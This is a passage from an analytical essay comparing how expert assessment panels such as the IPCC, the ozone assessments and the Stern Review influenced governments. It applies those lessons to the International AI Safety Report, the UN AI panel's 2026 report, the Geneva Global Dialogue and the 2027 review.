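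The IPCC's influence on laws and budgets is less clear. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990, although they might have risen further without the IPCC. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, less than two years after American delegates had helped to approve the IPCC's second assessment. Government approval may have made the science harder to dispute, but it did not reduce the cost of replacing coal and oil.

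Governments acted much faster on ozone, although they do not approve the text of the ozone assessments. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to halve the use of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, after a new round of assessments, they decided to phase out CFCs by 2000. Two years later they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

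The treaty is part of the explanation. It requires governments to review its controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. Governments can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. The experts therefore knew when governments would need their findings, and governments could act on them quickly.

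Circumstances helped too. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, days after a panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere.

The pesticide methyl bromide makes it possible to roughly separate the two explanations, because it came under the same treaty and expert panels. Developed countries were due to phase it out by 2005, but American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no good substitute, and the treaty's members granted the United States exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The panels worked much the same way for both chemicals, so the difference in results probably had more to do with the cost of giving each one up.

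### The agricultural assessment and the Stern Review

The World Bank and several UN agencies sponsored the agricultural assessment of 2005 to 2008, which had more than 400 authors. Its governing bureau included governments, companies, farmers' organisations and other groups, so the assessment combined features of the governmental and multi-stakeholder models. If taking part gave governments and companies a sense of ownership over a report, this one should have done well.

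Monsanto and Syngenta, which sold genetically modified seeds, withdrew before the assessment was finished. Fifty-eight governments approved the summary at the final meeting, in Johannesburg in April 2008. The United States, Canada and Australia did not fully approve it, and an annex records their reservations. All three were major crop exporters, and the assessment was sceptical about genetically modified crops and freer trade in food.

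Economic interests explain much of this, but the design probably made things worse. The assessment covered hunger, trade, biotechnology, the environment and the position of women in farming, so almost every government could find something to dislike. It also had no formal role in any negotiation, so a government that ignored it did not have to explain itself at a later meeting, as it might have to at a climate stocktake.

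The Stern Review had none of this machinery. Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, commissioned the economist Nicholas Stern to study the economics of climate change, and Stern's team published its findings in October 2006. The review estimated that unchecked warming would do damage equivalent to losing at least 5 per cent of global output every year, and perhaps 20 per cent, while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1 per cent.

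Economists, including William Nordhaus, objected that Stern's high estimate of damage depended on how much weight he gave to the distant future. At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent a year, close to the one Stern used, £100 of damage a century from now counts as about £25 today. At 4 per cent it counts as about £2. The choice of rate is partly ethical, and a panel of governments might never have agreed on it. Politicians around the world quoted Stern's results despite the dispute.

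In 2008 Britain passed the Climate Change Act, which set a legally binding target for cutting emissions by 2050. The Stern Review probably helped, because it came from the finance ministry and presented the cuts as good value. But Britain might well have passed a similar law without it, since Friends of the Earth had campaigned for one since 2005 and the opposition Conservatives had backed the idea before the review came out.

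| Case | Who settled the text | What governments did | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Scientists; governments approve the summaries | Agreed treaties and used IPCC figures in them, but emissions rose | Whole economies depend on fossil fuels |
| Ozone assessments | Experts | Phased out CFCs ahead of the original schedule | Few producers and affordable substitutes |
| Agricultural assessment | Experts; governments approved the summary | 58 approved it, but three big exporters held back | Trade and biotechnology interests |
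| Stern Review | A team appointed by one government | Britain passed a climate law | A popular campaign and cross-party support |

The four cases in the table are too few to show that panels should keep governments away from the text. The two reports that governments approved had the weaker results, but the subjects also differed greatly in difficulty. The selection is also biased, because people remember the Stern Review and forget the independent reports that few people read.

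What happened to the reports after publication seems a better guide to their influence. The ozone assessments fed into a review that governments had to hold, and the IPCC's figures got into the 2023 text through a similar review. The Stern Review went to a minister who had asked for it and controlled a budget. The agricultural assessment had no comparable review or minister to go to. Any of the four models could link a panel to one, whoever approves its reports.

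### The Boston University roundtables

Hughes makes the best recent case that governments should take part in the work itself, in a draft report from April 2025 on Boston University's website. She has studied the IPCC since 2008. To find lessons for the panel on antimicrobial resistance, she held roundtables and interviews with IPCC researchers, authors, secretariat staff and a former British delegate.

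Hughes concludes that the people who must act on a panel's findings should help produce them, partly because officials learn by commenting on drafts. Hughes also wants rules, in both the panel and the negotiations it serves, to make governments accountable for how they respond to the findings. The main example is the global stocktake.

The IPCC achieves this only for some governments. Of its 195 members, about 120 attend a typical plenary, and far fewer take an active part. Many of the others are developing countries that have no national climate assessment and so depend most on the IPCC's. Only half of the developing countries' official contacts nominated authors for the 2007 report, compared with more than 90 per cent in developed countries. Paying for travel does not solve the problem, partly because delegates on funded trips have to leave when a session overruns.

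It also matters which officials take part. Most governments assign IPCC work to an environment department, a climate office or the weather service, which may lack the authority to coordinate the rest of the government. The Stern Review had more of this authority behind it because the UK's finance minister commissioned it. A government that wanted to use an AI panel's work could likewise involve its finance ministry as well as its digital policy officials.

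The roundtables are good evidence about how the IPCC works but weaker evidence that participation leads to action. Most of the people Hughes consulted had worked for the IPCC or made a career of studying it, and she did not compare it with a similar panel that excluded governments. She also leaves some room for other designs, writing that whether the antimicrobial panel needed to be intergovernmental depended on whether governments would be the main users of its work. The panel's founders chose a committee of experts instead.

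### Official uses of the Safety Report

The Safety Report was written without government approval, and at least two governments may already have used it in their laws. The evidence comes mainly from *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a July discussion held under rules that kept the speakers anonymous.

One example is SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents. According to Tanner and colleagues, its public reporting provisions cover four categories of risk and draw on both the Safety Report and a state-commissioned report on advanced AI. California might have chosen the same categories based on its own report alone, so the Safety Report's contribution is hard to isolate.

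The other example is China. Participants said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and influence how people there track risks. Tanner and colleagues do not identify the provisions. The categories are also fairly general, and the EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" too. But if the participants were right, officials in two rival countries found the same report useful although neither government had approved any of its text.

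The Safety Report also reaches governments indirectly, because those that use the UN panel's findings may be using the report's as well. At the June briefing to the General Assembly, recorded by UN Transcripts, Maria Ressa said the panel had relied on the report's synthesis of AI's risks and effects.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN AI panel had its first real chance to influence governments in July 2026. When it published its Preliminary Report, António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. Five days later, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

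Governments responded politely to the report. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening session, records Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, saying it "will help us as policy leaders to make the right choices". Lesotho's deputy prime minister welcomed its emphasis on policy choices. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, said the report confirmed concerns that developing countries had raised all along, especially about the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few places.

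Uruguay's statement is the most informative, because it shows a bloc using the report to support a position it already held. The report is of some use to a delegate asking for money to build data centres, who can now cite the UN's own scientists on how unequal access is. But the statement is not evidence that the report changed anyone's mind.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, used the report in a similar way. Its Chinese-language article *International Community Calls for an Inclusive AI Governance System* (Wang and Chen, 2026) called the report an important reference for the discussions and quoted Song Haitao, one of the panel's Chinese members, praising China's work to build AI skills in developing countries. Song had said much the same on stage while presenting the panel's findings, which made it harder to separate the panel's evidence from his country's diplomacy.

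The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner and colleagues. The EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Both statements were consistent with what the United States and the EU had said when the Assembly created the panel and appointed its members.

One way to look for an effect is to compare governments' priorities before and after the report. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written comments before the Dialogue. The news site IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue's two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw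 views converging: balancing AI's benefits against its risks, closing gaps between countries, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally.

The co-chairs' statement that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone" resembles the panel's report, which traced the AI divide to countries' capacity to influence the technology as well as their access to it. But the G77 and China drew the same distinction in Geneva, so the co-chairs could have taken it from either source. The panel's influence on child protection is even harder to establish, because the G7 had adopted a declaration on children's online safety two weeks before the report appeared.

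| Step | Safety Report | UN panel's Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Officials cite it | The UN panel relied on it | Guterres and several governments praised it in Geneva |
| Governments adopt its terms | Its risk categories reportedly appear in Chinese law | The co-chairs' summary has similar wording on capacity |
| It shapes a negotiation | No clear example | The Dialogue discussed it but negotiated no agreement |
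| A law or budget changes | It contributed to California's reporting rules | No clear example |

This is not fair evidence that the Safety Report's design works better, because its first edition came out 18 months before the UN panel's report and lawmakers need time to act. Several participants in the July discussion thought the UN panel had already helped to widen the UN's agenda beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. Others found the Dialogue abstract and expected little from the General Assembly in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

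Governments were also making commitments elsewhere. In late June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring AI-led growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. These plans predated the panel's report, and they give governments other venues for AI policy if they dislike what they hear at the UN.

The UN could learn more about cause and effect by running a small trial. Panel members can't visit every capital, so the UN could invite governments to request a briefing on the 2027 report and draw lots to decide who gets one first. After six months, researchers could compare how often ministries in the two groups had used the findings in draft laws or budgets. This would show whether contact with the experts makes officials more likely to use their work, though it wouldn't measure the effect of the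 panel's design. Uganda's representative told the General Assembly in June that developing countries lack the scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems, so governments like Uganda's may have the most to gain from a briefing.

### The 2027 review

Governments will soon have to judge the panel for themselves. The UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel and the Dialogue lets the Assembly decide whether their terms continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Tanner and colleagues place the review in May 2027, alongside the second Dialogue, but under the resolution it comes later.

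Under the resolution, the panel presents its next report at the Dialogue in New York in May. The Dialogue's co-chairs then consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which feed into the review. The co-chairs must take account of the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other groups, but the resolution does not mention the panel's report at this stage. The IPCC has a firmer position in the global stocktake. The co-chairs could make up for this omission by listing the panel's main findings in their summary and asking governments to respond to each one.

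At the review, the Assembly could keep the panel as it is, change its terms or close it. It could also do nothing, since the resolution says only that it "may" decide. The panel has no expiry date, but its members' terms end in February 2029, so the Assembly would still have to appoint a new group.

The United States could not close the panel alone. The developing countries' bloc has 134 members, enough to win a two-thirds vote of all 193 states if it stayed united. It could try to bring back the plenary that negotiators dropped in 2025, or to require the practical recommendations it asked for in June 2026. Richer countries, which are three of the panel's four donors, could respond by withholding voluntary contributions, so both sides have a reason to compromise.

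The Dialogue's future also matters to the panel, which has to present its annual report there. Participants in the July discussion said the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution is less clear. It calls for a meeting every year, alternating between Geneva and New York, but names host UN events only for 2026 and 2027. If governments let the Dialogue lapse, the panel could still brief the General Assembly, but ministers would have no regular occasion to discuss its findings.
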